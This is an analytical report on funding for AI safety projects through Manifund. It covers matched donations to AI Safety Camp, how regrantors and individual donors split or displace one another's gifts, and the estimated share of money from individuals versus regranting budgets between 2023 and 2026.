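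The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants for matching choose how many dollars they want for each dollar they raise, how much they hope to raise, and a deadline. The software favours applicants who accept matching. It first calculates what each applicant would receive without matching, then estimates how much value the outside donations would add and scales up the evaluators' estimates accordingly. A charity that asks for matching can therefore receive a larger recommendation, but it may not collect the full amount.

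Before turning to Manifund, AI Safety Camp appealed for one-to-one matched donations on Every.org, another giving site, and raised $20,000. Two donors gave a total of $15,000 for projects that aim to stop or pause AI development, and a third gave $5,000 with no restrictions. Mid-sized gifts like the $5,000 one had disappeared from the camp's Manifund pages, which may be partly because donors gave elsewhere.

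That left $90,000 of the match for donors on Manifund to claim. The page still had no pledges in late January. The arrangement was meant to help many donors coordinate, but Makiievskyi then met the minimum alone by giving $40,000, twice the amount required. The ledger lists four more gifts after his, of $50, $90, $50 and $100. Those donors did not benefit from the minimum's refund protection because it had already been met.

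The organisers seem to have thought that his $40,000 brought in another $40,000 from Tallinn. The Manifund page still listed the remaining match as $90,000, but another version of the same appeal listed it as $50,000, which is what would be left after matching his gift. This is decent evidence that they counted it, but no public record confirms that the matching money was paid. Even if it was, it might not appear on Manifund, because the fund named a different charity, Ashgro, to receive the camp's grant.

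To meet the conditions, donors on Manifund also had to email the organisers a receipt and agree to let the Survival and Flourishing Fund contact them. The fund required the camp to receive the donation by March 31st. The first withdrawal on Ellen's profile after the $40,000 gift came about three months later, probably after that date. This would not matter if the fund counted money held by Manifund as received. The fund also described its offers as non-binding.

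The fund paid out only when a charity had claimed at least $10,000 of matching money in a quarter, so the conditions were less favourable to small donors than "every dollar is matched" suggests. The four small gifts came to $290 and could be matched only if they were counted in the same quarter as someone else's large gift.

The matching money did not necessarily increase the total given to charity. AI Safety Camp explained on Every.org that the fund would otherwise hold the money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. The match therefore gave the camp extra money, but a donor who thought Tallinn's other grants were just as good had no reason to count it as a bonus. The fund would also match donations that people had already planned to make, so a matched gift does not prove that the match persuaded anyone.

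One stated aim of the scheme was to defer, to some extent, to other donors about how much a charity should receive. In this case, most of the deference would have been to Makiievskyi. There was also some overlap between the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators and the camp's supporters, so the match was not entirely independent of the endorsements that donors could already read. The camp's entire recommendation came from a panel of three. Its two named members were Nell Watson, who had given $200 to the 11th edition after working on several projects through the camp, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose praise opens the camp's appeals. The fund did not publish their individual ratings, and nothing suggests that either did anything improper.

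If the fund matched the full $40,290, the 12th edition's appeal brought in about $80,600. The organisers had put basic costs at up to $126,000, so they would have needed the rest from the fund's ordinary grant, the Every.org donations or elsewhere. Ellen's profile lists no fundraiser for a 13th edition.

### Who gave, and what they said about it

Across the three editions, Makiievskyi gave $62,600 and Mont gave $27,030, together 58% of everything the camp raised on Manifund. Makiievskyi, whose profile describes him as a "gambler", has given much larger sums to other projects, including $150,000 to a documentary about AI risk. Manifund's records show that he deposited money shortly before his two largest gifts to the camp, so he seems to have given his own money rather than a regrantor's budget. Anyone can open an account and donate as he did, but the scale of his giving is closer to that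 of a small foundation.

The 65 gifts came from at most 57 accounts, because at least five donors gave more than once. Mont and Makiievskyi each gave three times and Bushnaq gave twice. Manifund's records also show gifts of $75, $50 and $50 from Brian E, a former participant, and gifts of $10 to each of the 10th and 11th editions from an unnamed account, which also gave $10 to several other projects.

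The ledger is a good record of the money that passed through Manifund, but it leaves out supporters who gave by other routes. A private donor sent €5,000 before the first Manifund pledges came in. Chris Leong, who took part in the 2020 camp and later led a project, said in a comment that he had made a small donation on another platform.

Many of the smaller donors had been to the camp. On the 11th edition's page, 12 donors left comments beside their donation amounts, and eight described taking part. Bushnaq wrote that without the sixth camp he would probably have started working in AI safety at least a year later, if at all. Ariel Gil, who gave $100, said much the same about his own career and added that the camp had led to his work on European AI standards. Tristan Williams, who gave $100 after leading a project, had doubts about stipends but thought it obvious that the organisers should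 be paid.

Donors left similar comments on the other two pages. Changbai Li, who gave $100 to the 10th edition, wrote that the camp had been his first chance to work with people in the field. Erik Leklem was taking part in a project when he gave to the 12th. He said the camp had encouraged him to leave a career in the US government for AI safety, and he hoped his money would help efforts to slow AI development.

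These donors knew things about the camp that an outsider could not easily find out, but they were also the people most likely to think well of it. Someone who had dropped out in the second week, or found the project a waste of time, would have had little reason to donate. The donors' comments are good evidence that the camp helped some people a lot, but readers can infer little from them about how often it did.

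Donors without that experience tended to rely on price or on other people's opinions. Jay Bailey gave $1,000 because the camp was much cheaper than the alternatives he knew of and seemed to have produced people who went on to do good work, though he said this was "largely based on vibes". Chen gave $1,000 and said he was mostly deferring to what he had read online. On the 10th edition's page, Isaak Freeman said he had not evaluated the camp in depth but thought it deserved a seed grant and more attention. Richard Ngo commented only that the camp seemed important and underfunded.

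The commenters' reasons for giving may not explain most of the money. The 12 donors who explained their donations on the 11th edition's page gave $8,760, or 19% of its total. Mont and Makiievskyi together gave $32,020 and explained nothing there. The page therefore shows a good deal about why former participants gave $50 or $100, but almost nothing about why donors gave the larger sums that let the camp run. Nik Samoylov gave $5,000 to the 10th edition and left no explanation, only the transaction on his profile.

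## How do regrantors and individual donors combine on one proposal?

Makiievskyi and Mont, who gave most of the money for AI Safety Camp, were private individuals. On many other Manifund proposals, regrantors give the large sums, and people donating their own money give before or after them. The order matters because a later gift may increase the project's total funding or may only replace money that someone else would have given.

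### Paying the minimum and leaving the rest

In late 2024, Gavin Leech, in *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, asked for money to update a survey of AI safety research. He and a collaborator had written the first edition unpaid, summarising every live project in the field. He now offered three versions:

- $8,000 would pay for 80 hours of work and a "bare bones" update.
- $13,000 would add much more checking and commentary.
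- $17,000 would add a section on academic work and a polished report for policymakers.

Neel Nanda, a regrantor, paid the whole $8,000 minimum. He thought newcomers benefit from having every research area and its key links in one place, and Leech had convinced him that enough people still read the old survey. He doubted that much had changed since 2023. He expected the cheap version to contain more errors, but thought readers would point out most of them in the comments and that a more expensive version would have errors too. He said he would be "fine to see others funding it higher".

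After that, the survey was going ahead, and further donations affected only how thorough it would be. Kidd added $1,000 from his regranting budget, Makiievskyi gave as well, and the total reached about $10,000. Matt Putz, who had heard of the survey through a post by Austin Chen, then commented that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, planned to recommend another $5,000. A private donor offered to cover the rest, and Leech wrote, "please stop sending me money". Chen changed the funding limit to show that the project needed no more.

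Manifund later received another $10,000 for the survey, possibly from the same private donor, and Leech said the money would partly fund the 2025 edition. The survey therefore raised roughly $20,000 on Manifund, or $25,000 if Open Philanthropy paid its planned grant.

The proposal met its minimum because of Nanda's grant, but the survey might have happened without it. Somebody else with $10,000 to spare could have paid the minimum a few weeks later. Nanda couldn't have known that, and his money let Leech's team start work sooner. Leech has since become a regrantor himself. He paid the full cost of a later edition and, in a comment on Manifund, disclosed that he had run the earlier ones and said that neither he nor his company would take any of the money.

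Kidd paid the minimum for two larger projects in 2024. Around May he gave $39,000 towards an AI safety textbook, partly because one of its authors could not start full-time work without six months of confirmed funding. He gave no more because he had other good uses for the money and thought the authors could probably raise the rest, perhaps from other regrantors. Around September he paid the $25,000 minimum for PIBBSS, an organisation that helps academics from other fields do exploratory AI safety research. He wanted other donors to "have time to consider the project's merits". He also thought an established organisation with a large budget needed his money less than smaller, more speculative projects.

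In each case the recipient could begin without waiting for a crowd, though later donors had to give without the protection of a refund.

### Giving early and asking others to follow

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. A month later, in *Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary*, Michaël Trazzi (2024) proposed a one-hour film about the bill that would present both its supporters and its opponents. He expected to need six weeks and $55,000.

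Chen gave $10,000 of his own money and then, when the film had raised $16,000, recommended it to small donors. In a draft of his appeal on a Manifund page, he disclosed his gift and explained that Trazzi had already interviewed the main people on both sides. He also expected Trazzi "to be able to effectively use much more", which was useful to anyone wondering whether another donation would make a difference. His gift makes the recommendation harder to dismiss, though he helps run the site and has an interest in its fundraisers doing well.

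Swante Scholz gave the film $23,140 in four instalments, according to his list of donations. He liked the choice of interviewees and wanted more documentaries about AI safety. Nevin Freeman gave $5,000 and hoped the film would help busy people like himself understand the bill. In his comment on Manifund, he asked for a clear account of why opponents were against it, which he thought would be the hardest part to get right with the interviews Trazzi had so far. Kidd gave $6,000 as a regrantor.

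The film eventually raised about $119,000 on its page, more than twice its goal. In Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*, Trazzi counts another $4,000 from a grant Kidd had made to a different project and $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for a total of about $143,000. He spent $157,000 and took 27 weeks.

Chen, Scholz, Freeman and Kidd gave $44,140 between them, 37% of the money raised on the page. Most of the total came in after Chen's appeal. The appeal may have prompted those donations, or the film may have attracted donors over time without it. Scholz, Freeman and Kidd did not credit Chen in their comments.

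Trazzi received more money than he had asked for but was short of it for much of the production. In December and January he could not afford to hire the people he needed, but by February he had seven working full-time. He thought many of his problems came from trying to finish quickly with too few staff and having to raise more money before he could hire. Next time he would start with a fixed timeline and a realistic budget. Donors who gave when the total was $16,000 were funding a film that was meant to be cheaper and quicker to make than the final one.

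### Funding only part of the minimum

A regrantor can also pledge less than a project needs and rely on other people for the rest. Around November 2024, Kidd commented on a proposal to analyse the impact of AI safety organisations. He wanted to see more public work of this kind, but decided to fund the proposal only partly, "to give other donors room to contribute and mitigate my conflict of interest".

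Kidd had a substantial conflict of interest. He helped run one AI safety organisation, sat on the board of another and advised several more, so the study might evaluate his own work. He also thought his future as a regrantor probably depended on how well the projects he funded turned out. He therefore asked the researcher, Mikolaj, to publish the key results in a database where other people could spot discrepancies. Splitting the cost among several funders would also help, because Mikolaj would have less to lose by displeasing one of them.

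But sharing the cost works only if other funders contribute, and here they apparently didn't. Kidd's transactions up to April 2025 include no payment to the project, and neither does Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which lists regrantors' grants from then until June 2026. Most likely, the proposal missed its minimum and Manifund returned his pledge, though the researcher may have dropped the idea for some other reason. If the proposal did miss its minimum, Kidd's restraint contributed to that, and AI safety organisations received a little less scrutiny than he had wanted.

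Leaving room for other donors is safer when a project can start on a small sum. Kidd gave $2,000 to Calibration City, a forecasting tool built by wasabipesto. He said he wanted to leave them space and expected more from other projects. The project received his money in about September 2024, and Chen added $5,000 the following May.

Kidd used a more exact rule for a 2024 conference on AI, animals and digital minds. He cared about the sessions on whether AI systems might be sentient, which made up about a quarter of the programme, so he paid a quarter of the $5,500 cost, rounded up from $1,375 to $1,500. He thought animal welfare donors would find the conference relatively easy to fund. On the same reasoning, he gave $7,500 to the next conference, a quarter of its cost. This is a sensible way for donors with different interests to split a cost, provided each pays for the part they want.

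Kidd funded a proposal in full when he believed he knew more than other funders. In late 2024 he paid all $14,901 for a part-time research training course in Australia, explaining that he expected to have a better-informed opinion of the local researchers than other funders would. He had grown familiar with them over several years of conferences.

### Apart Research's appeal

Apart Research runs weekend research competitions, called sprints, and helps promising participants publish their work. In its appeal, Apart Research (2025) warned that its funding would run out in June 2025. It set a minimum of $10,000 and a goal of $954,800, enough for a year. The minimum would have kept very little of the organisation going. According to the proposal, even $120,000 would have meant cutting staff and every programme, and three months of normal work would cost $238,700.

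With three weeks left in Apart Research's campaign, ten people had pledged a total of $346, in amounts from $10 to $60. One worried supporter, who had given about $300 the previous December, published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. The supporter asked whether major funders had withdrawn, why Apart had no reserves, and why the minimum was so high when money was coming in so slowly. The supporter also noted that Manifund campaigns often received $1,000 or $2,000 from regrantors.

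Apart's project eventually raised much more, about $135,000, of which $115,000 came from four regrantors, according to Manifund. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 because he thought that getting people to experiment for themselves was probably the best form of AI safety outreach and that Apart did it very well. Kidd gave $10,000 in two grants, Leech gave $5,000 and Nuño Sempere gave $50. Manifund lists grants from newest to oldest, which suggests that Ngo's came first, so he probably gave ten times the project's minimum before the other three gave anything.

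Everyone else gave about $20,000 in total. Many of the small donors had first-hand experience of Apart, as AI Safety Camp's had of the camp. Jeremias Ferrao, who gave $60, wrote on Manifund that Apart's competitions and fellowship had led to his first workshop publication. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the people behind the textbook that Kidd had funded, pledged $10 and commented that Apart had helped him try out ideas quickly. Michal Bravansky wrote that he gave $100 because he valued individual fellowships in a field "increasingly dominated by generic, MATS-like alternatives". Kidd, who gave the project $10,000, co-directs MATS.

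The $135,000 was a seventh of the goal and a little more than the $120,000 that Apart had said would keep its place in the field. Apart was also raising money elsewhere, so the page doesn't show its whole income. Apart was still operating in November 2025, when it was looking for more money and reported 45 competitions, three more than in the appeal.

### When a gift only replaces someone else's money

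Suppose a proposal is $10,000 short of its minimum and a regrantor has decided to cover whatever is missing on the closing date. If an individual donor gives $2,000 before then, the regrantor pays only $8,000 and the project still receives $10,000. The regrantor can give the remaining $2,000 to her next choice, so the individual has in effect funded that choice, even though the donor's name appears on the first project's page.

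AI safety funders often describe this displacement by saying that one grant "funges" with another, from "fungible". For example, Kidd wrote around May 2024 that he would probably support the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, but would first look for projects where his grants "funge less" with those of the big institutions.

Displacement doesn't necessarily waste money. If the individual donor trusts the regrantor's judgement, she may be happy to pay for the next project on the regrantor's list. Displacement is a loss only if she thinks that project is worse than the one she would have chosen.

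Now suppose the same proposal has $8,000 of its $10,000 minimum, it closes tonight, and nobody else will pledge. A donor who gives $2,000 releases the whole $10,000, moving that money from everyone's second choices to this project. She shouldn't be credited with the full $10,000, because the other donors would have spent their $8,000 on some other charity if the project had failed.

To compare the cases, assume that a dollar spent on this project does as much good as $1.50 spent anywhere else.

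| Situation | What her $2,000 changes | Gain compared with giving it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A regrantor would have covered the gap | The regrantor has $2,000 more for other projects | $0 |
| The minimum has been met and nobody reacts to her gift | The project has $2,000 more | $1,000 |
| Her gift completes a minimum that nobody else would have completed | The project has $10,000 instead of nothing | $5,000 |

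The gift, the project and the donor's opinion of the project are the same in all three rows, so the gain depends entirely on what other people would have done, which she usually has to guess. If she thinks the first and third rows are equally likely, her expected gain is $2,500.

A donor can sometimes tell from the amounts whether a larger funder is filling a gap or giving a fixed sum. Leech's private donor offered to make up the difference, so any later gift would have reduced that donor's contribution dollar for dollar. Mont rounded up the total for AI Safety Camp's 11th edition, and would probably have given $100 more if one of the earlier $100 donors had not given. Ngo's $100,000 to Apart seems to have been a fixed sum, because it is a round number far above the minimum and far below the goal. He probably didn't adjust it for the $346 that others had already pledged, so Apart's small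 donors probably did add to its budget.

Projects occasionally return displaced money to the donors. The organisers of a study on reducing the need for sleep, unrelated to AI, raised donations on Manifund and then found a large outside funder. In a comment on Manifund's *Ozempic for sleep*, they wrote that it was "only fair" to return everyone's personal donations, and that Manifund had agreed to reverse them. This let the original donors choose again how to use the money, whereas keeping the donations and asking the new funder for less would have left the spare money with that funder. Leech did something similar, with less trouble, by telling people to stop donating.

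### Waiting for someone else

Displacement gives every funder a reason to hold back. A regrantor who likes a project would rather another regrantor paid for it, because then the project goes ahead and she keeps her budget. But if they all reason this way, the project can go unfunded even though any one of them would have paid for it if the others couldn't.

Two regrantors who both want a project funded, but would each rather the other paid, face what game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each thinks a $10,000 project would do as much good as $15,000 spent on her next choice, and they must decide separately at the last minute. A regrantor who pays gains $5,000 worth of good. One who holds back gains $15,000 worth if the other pays and nothing otherwise. If each pays one time in three, neither can do better by paying more or less often, since a one-in-three chance of $15,000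 is worth the same as a certain $5,000. Both then hold back 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, of the time, and the project goes unfunded.

Adding more regrantors makes it more likely that nobody funds the proposal, because each relies more on the others to pay. With *n* regrantors in the same position, the chance that nobody pays is (2/3) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1), which is about 60% when there are five.

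The real failure rate is surely lower. Manifund's regrantors can see one another's pledges, talk in private and differ in which projects they favour. The organisers can also ask for an extension. But delay harms a project even if the money eventually arrives, as Trazzi found when he could not hire in December.

Public comments can help by letting funders tell one another what they plan to do. Nanda's comment on the survey is a good example. He paid for the cheapest version, explained why that was enough for him, and invited others to pay for more. A reader who wanted the $13,000 version could reasonably conclude that Nanda would not pay for it.

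Kidd's comment about PIBBSS, by contrast, gave other donors a reason to hold back. He wrote that he might give "significantly more" later if he could not find better grants or if PIBBSS failed to raise the money, so some of their gifts might only have replaced money he would have given. Anyone who read this as a promise and held back would have been disappointed. Neither Kidd's transactions nor Manifund's list of grants up to June 2026 includes a second grant from him to the project, perhaps because neither of his conditions was ever met. The next grant from a regrantor on that list was $25,000 from Leech in December 2025, more than a year after Kidd's.

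Donors can also misread a lack of pledges, which may mean that every expert has rejected the proposal or that nobody has looked at it. When Nanda gave $60,000 to *Asterisk* magazine's AI blogging fellowship in June 2025, he explained that it had "fallen through the cracks" of the usual funders and that there was no adverse selection in supporting it, meaning that other funders' absence was not a sign that they had found something wrong. A comment like this can be very useful to the next donor, as long as it is true.

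Apart's supporters had the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the discussion under *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, one reader wondered whether Open Philanthropy had pulled out and prompted other funders to follow. Someone replying for Apart said that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn nothing, although it had given less than Apart hoped. The immediate cause was a rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund, which according to Apart had rated the application highly but was short of money. A rejected applicant has an incentive to favour that explanation, but offering it was still better than leaving donors to rely on rumour.

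Chen also asked about Apart's change of leadership. The team replied on Manifund that co-founder Esben Kran had become chairman and interim chief executive while he built a for-profit sister company. His main task was to find his replacement. Donors could then weigh this information without each having to ask for it.

A regrantor who wants others to contribute could go further than any of these comments by pledging $5,000 towards a $10,000 minimum and announcing that she will not add more. Other donors would then know that their pledges might decide whether the project is funded. But if the total is $8,000 on the last evening, she can either let the project fail or break her word and add the missing $2,000. Donors who expect her to add it have no more reason to pledge than they had before her announcement.

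## How much money comes from individuals and how much from regrantor budgets?

In 2023, the only year for which Manifund has published a split, people without regranting budgets gave about 5% of the money that went to grants. Since then, Manifund has published detailed figures for regrantors but no total for everyone else. If we count only a few well-documented gifts from individuals, they make up about 8% of the combined total since the start of 2024. The true share must be higher, but it is probably not close to half.

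### The 2023 split

When Manifund launched regranting in 2023, it planned to allocate about $2 million over six months. According to Manifund's review of the year, $2.012 million went to grants. Of that, $95,000 came from "unaffiliated" donors, meaning people who were not regrantors, which leaves about $1.92 million from regrantors. Another $45,000 went into impact certificates, the only part of the site where funders could hope to get money back, and unaffiliated donors supplied $40,000 of it.

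These totals cover every cause. Technical AI safety projects received $1.57 million and AI governance projects received $112,000, with some projects counted in both figures. Manifund didn't separately split AI safety funding into individual and regrantor money, but AI safety made up so much of the total that its split can't have been very different from the overall one unless outside donors strongly preferred other causes.

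About forty people gave the $95,000. Manifund thanked its ten largest individual donors by name and listed their gifts, which ranged from $4,000 to $25,000. These add up to $100,740, more than the amount attributed to all forty. The list may include certificate purchases or money that donors added to regrantors' budgets. Joel Becker, a regrantor, recalled in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that Cullen O'Keefe was the only person he saw add to anyone's budget, and that O'Keefe also gave $4,700 directly to a project. "Cullen O" is listed at $8,710, so about $4,000 of that may have gone into budgets. Subtracting it still leaves the ten donors' total slightly above $95,000.

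The mismatch hardly affects the split, because outsiders would have supplied less than 10% of the grant money even if they had given twice what Manifund reported. It does suggest that the other thirty or so donors gave very little in total.

Counting donors gives a very different picture from counting dollars. MATS, the training programme where Kidd is now chief executive, received $190,000 from six individual donors and two regrantors. One of the regrantors, Tristan Hume of the AI company Anthropic, directed $150,000 of the total.

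The unnamed donor behind the first round, whom Manifund calls "D", chose five regrantors and funded their budgets, which totaled $1.4 million. Manifund funded eleven smaller budgets, mainly from a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant. If D is a person, one individual supplied roughly fifteen times as much as the forty who gave directly. The split between individual donations and regrantor budgets shows who chose the projects, but it is a poor guide to how much of the money originally came from individuals.

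### From 2024 to mid-2026

Manifund keeps a dashboard of every grant made through the regranting programme. By 6 July 2026, it listed 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. The 2025 programme ran from April 2025 to June 2026, so anyone calculating annual figures has to add up the individual entries, most of which Manifund rounds to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Period | Regrantors | Everyone else |
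|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $1.92 million | $95,000 |
| January 2024 to March 2025 | about $1.2 million | no published total |
| April to December 2025 | $1.14 million (99 grants) | no published total |
| January to June 2026 | $0.84 million (47 grants) | no published total |

The second row is what remains of the $5.1 million after subtracting the others, and it could easily be off by $200,000. For example, Dan Hendrycks's $190,000 grant towards a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge could belong in either row. Manifund's appeal for its 2026 programme dates the grant to January 2024, but the review of 2023 describes Hendrycks using up his budget in the last weeks of that year.

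The figures in the later rows are more reliable. Manifund announced that it had raised $2.25 million "so far" for the 2025 programme, while the dashboard lists a budget of $2.1 million. Manifund's 5% charge for running costs would account for nearly all of the difference. Regrantors had spent about $2.0 million by the end of June 2026. A few grants had nothing to do with AI, such as $5,000 for an organ donation project, but grants with clearly unrelated titles made up only about 2% of the money.

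Two regrantors, Neel Nanda and Joel Becker, gave about $800,000 of the $2.0 million. Most grants were much smaller than theirs, and about half were for $5,000 or less. The regranting money is therefore nearly as concentrated as the individual gifts to AI Safety Camp, where two donors gave 58%.

Individual giving is harder to total, but some large gifts are on record. Makiievskyi's $150,000 to a documentary must have come after 2023, because Manifund's list for that year shows only $11,530 from "Anton M". The 11th and 12th editions of AI Safety Camp raised about $85,000, apparently nearly all from individuals. Chen, Scholz and Freeman gave $38,140 of their own money to the SB 1047 film. These gifts total a little over $270,000, compared with about $3.2 million from regrantors between January 2024 and June 2026.

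That is the source of the 8% figure, which is a minimum because it leaves out most of the film's donors, everyone who gave to Apart, and hundreds of other project pages. But individuals would have had to give nearly twelve times the documented amount to match the regrantors, and nothing in the public record suggests that they did.

### Why the site's total doesn't settle it

Manifund pays out large sums that come from neither individual donors nor regrantors. Individual giving is therefore much less than the $12.9 million left after subtracting the regrantors' $5.1 million from the $18 million on Manifund's home page.

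In early 2024, Manifund hosted a round of grants for the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog funded 33 projects directly for $1.35 million, and investors put about $50,000 into 12 others. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, decides which proposals it funds. He uses Manifund because he ran an earlier round himself and found that "Sending money is terrible." The 2024 round was worth more than all the regranting in the fifteen months to March 2025, and it covered many causes besides AI.

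Manifund also makes grants of its own. In Manifund's newsletter *The Fox Says* (2026), Mox, a San Francisco workspace for AI safety and related groups, appealed for its second year of funding and reported a $500,000 grant from Manifund. The appeal included an anonymous donor's offer to match gifts up to $100,000 if Mox raised at least $50,000. If a hundred people gave $1,000 each, the matching donor would provide half of the resulting $200,000.

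Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, puts its 2024 giving at $1.6 million, down 16.4% from the year before. But it counts only 24 grants, fewer than the Astral Codex Ten round alone, and cites the form for private foundations as its source, although Manifund is a public charity. Even an accurate total would not show how much came from regrantors and how much from other donors.

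### Eight projects from the 2025 programme

The dashboard ranks projects by how much regrantors gave them in the 2025 programme and, for the top eight, also shows the total each project raised from everyone. The table below covers this small sample of eight. "Other money" is the total minus the regrantors' grants, and zero means less than about $1,000.

| Project | What it does | Grants from regrantors | Regrantor money | Other money |
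|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research on the transition to very advanced AI | 5 | $365,000 | 0 |
| Lyptus Research | Early-stage AI safety research in Sydney | 2 | $150,000 | 0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue | 4 | $135,000 | $103,000 |
| Apart Research | Research competitions | 5 | $115,000 | $20,000 |
| Gradual disempowerment film | Feature film about people losing influence to AI | 3 | $100,000 | 0 |
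| AI Digest | Interactive explanations of AI | 7 | $97,000 | $1,000 |
| Acausal research | How AI systems should treat agents they can reason about but not contact | 4 | $80,000 | 0 |
| Asterisk fellowship | Trains bloggers to write about AI | 2 | $70,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **32** | **$1,112,000** | **$124,000** |

Regrantors made 32 grants worth 90% of the money. One of these, Nuño Sempere's $50 to Apart, was under $1,000. The other $124,000 is counted as "unknown" because the dashboard does not separate large gifts from small ones or show how many people gave. Some of it may be older regrants, since a project's total includes everything it has ever raised on its page.

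The 90% figure applies to these eight projects and can't be generalized to all of Manifund. The projects were listed because regrantors gave them so much, so regrantors' share was bound to be high. The 12th AI Safety Camp raised about $40,000 during the same period, apparently without any regrantor, so it could not have made the list. In a sample of the camp's three editions, individuals would have given most or all of the money, though only 3% of it in small gifts.

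Lightcone received $103,000 of the $124,000 that came from outside regrantor budgets. Without Lightcone, the outside share falls to 2%. Five of the eight projects received essentially nothing from anyone but regrantors. Some of these may never have needed crowdfunding. Nanda asked Forethought to apply and gave it $200,000, and he offered to fund the *Asterisk* fellowship in full. The 2023 review noted that regrantors tend to prefer projects they start themselves. When a few people who know the recipient can cover the whole cost, other donors have little reason to add small amounts.

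Lightcone is different in that many LessWrong users have some reason to support it, much as former participants supported the camp. Their donations might explain its other money, but the dashboard does not identify the donors, and one or two large gifts could account for most of it.

### Whose money was it?

A regrantor can give from her regranting budget or from her own money, and the two can look identical on a project page. Four regrantors gave $135,000 of Lightcone's $238,000. Marius Hobbhahn wrote that his $25,000 was about half of his "remaining regranting funding", but the other three, who gave $110,000 between them, described their gifts simply as donations. Budgets supplied 57% of Lightcone's total if all four regrantors gave from them, but 11% if those three gave personally.

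Alexandra Bates, Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen were probably using their regrantor budgets. Each gave a total of $100,000 across the 2025 programme, and that was the minimum budget Manifund had announced for its regrantors. Three people are unlikely to have reached exactly that sum if some of the gifts had been their own money.

Austin Chen's grants are harder to classify. The dashboard lists 30 from him in the 2025 programme, worth about $92,000. He has had a regranting budget since 2023, but he also gives personally, as he did to the SB 1047 film. His profile, Manifund's *Austin Chen*, lets visitors add to his regranting budget. It shows a charity balance and a small cash balance, but no separate balance for money that others have entrusted to him. It lists his outgoing gifts by project and amount, including a $200 pledge to a group in Portugal, but doesn't show whether the money came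 from him, Manifund or a visitor.

Counting all of Chen's grants as personal would reduce the total for regrantor spending in the 2025 programme by less than 5%. Whether a grant was personal matters much more for a single small project, where Chen may be the only donor.

A donation's size doesn't show whether it came from a regrantor's budget or was a personal gift either. Seventeen of the 146 grants in the 2025 programme were under $1,000, including $502 from Kidd for a researcher's travel from China and $501 from Nanda for free AI safety books. Sorting donations by amount would count these as small gifts from the public. The seventeen grants total about $8,000, so this mistake would barely change the dollar totals, but it could noticeably inflate a count of small donors.

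Money that individuals add to a regrantor's budget causes the opposite mistake. When Becker spent what O'Keefe had given him, an individual's money became a regrantor's grant. Such donations were rare in 2023. Manifund had hoped that good grants would persuade people to support the regrantors who made them, but it found that individuals gave "very little" that way compared with what they gave to specific projects.

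Some newer funding involves both individual donors and regrantors. Makiievskyi, AI Safety Camp's largest individual donor, helps run grantmaking.ai, which is similar to a foundation. According to Manifund's July 2026 newsletter, *Find funding, fast*, Makiievskyi is one of its three organisers, and it opened with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. Kidd, Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, all Manifund regrantors, were the first reviewers, and Manifund was helping with the payments. Manifund did not say who provided the $1 million.

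### When donors become regrantors

In 2026, Manifund began letting people with at least $50,000 become self-funded regrantors. It handles the paperwork, offers them proposals to consider, and puts them in contact with other regrantors. These donors are individuals giving their own money, but if Manifund lists them with the regrantors whose budgets it funds, the regrantors' share of funding will rise even when the same people give the same money to the same projects.

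Makiievskyi gave $40,000 to the 12th camp as an individual. If he had given another $10,000 elsewhere that year and joined the new scheme, the same $40,000 could have appeared as a regrant, and the camp's fundraiser would have looked as if an appointed expert had endorsed it.

Self-funded regrantors can also make investments and loans. Manifund gives the example of Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF, a fund that makes quick AI safety grants. He arranged investments of $400,000 and $350,000 in two companies and a $400,000 loan to a third organisation. These three deals total $1.15 million, more than half of what regrantors gave in the 2025 programme, and none of them is among its 146 grants. When a company repays a loan or an investor sells a stake, Manifund's general policy is to return the money to the regrantor's account. A $400,000 loan that is repaid and lent again would appear as $800,000 of funding,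 though the donor put in only $400,000. Totals that mix loans with grants will therefore become harder to compare with earlier years.

A smaller experiment began when the AI researcher Leo Gao asked Chen for help with the practical side of giving out "microgrants". Gao launched the programme the same day. He wanted unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate over, and by July 2026 he had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety work. The $100,000 total is slightly more than all outside donors together gave to grants in 2023. None of this money appears under Gao's name on the regranting dashboard.

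Manifund treats Gao's programme as a trial of having employees of AI companies pay for part of their own regranting budgets, which it wants to do more widely. It says many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies and, until now, have had "taste, but not liquidity". It has not said how much of Gao's $100,000 was his own.

Shared budgets will be even harder to sort than the gifts to Lightcone. Suppose an employee puts $50,000 into a budget and Manifund's donors put in another $50,000. If she then grants $10,000 to a project, half of it could fairly count as an individual gift, but the project's page would show one grant of $10,000. Readers would need to know how the budget was funded to divide the grant.

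### The 2026 programme

Manifund has asked donors for at least $2 million for regranting in 2026, and would like $5 million. With $2 million, it planned to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start, and more to those who did well. With $5 million, it would give 15 experienced regrantors $200,000 each to start and another 20 people $50,000 each. Those budgets total $4 million, leaving $1 million for increases and costs.

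There is no public figure for how much of this Manifund has raised. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, which was online in early September 2026, still says "If we raise $2m". By then, the plan had also changed to budgets of $50,000 for each of 34 candidates, which would cost $1.7 million in total. Many of the candidates had said yes, but Manifund didn't yet know whether others were interested.

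There is also no figure for what the 2026 programme has granted. The $0.84 million that regrantors gave between January and June 2026 all belongs to the 2025 programme.

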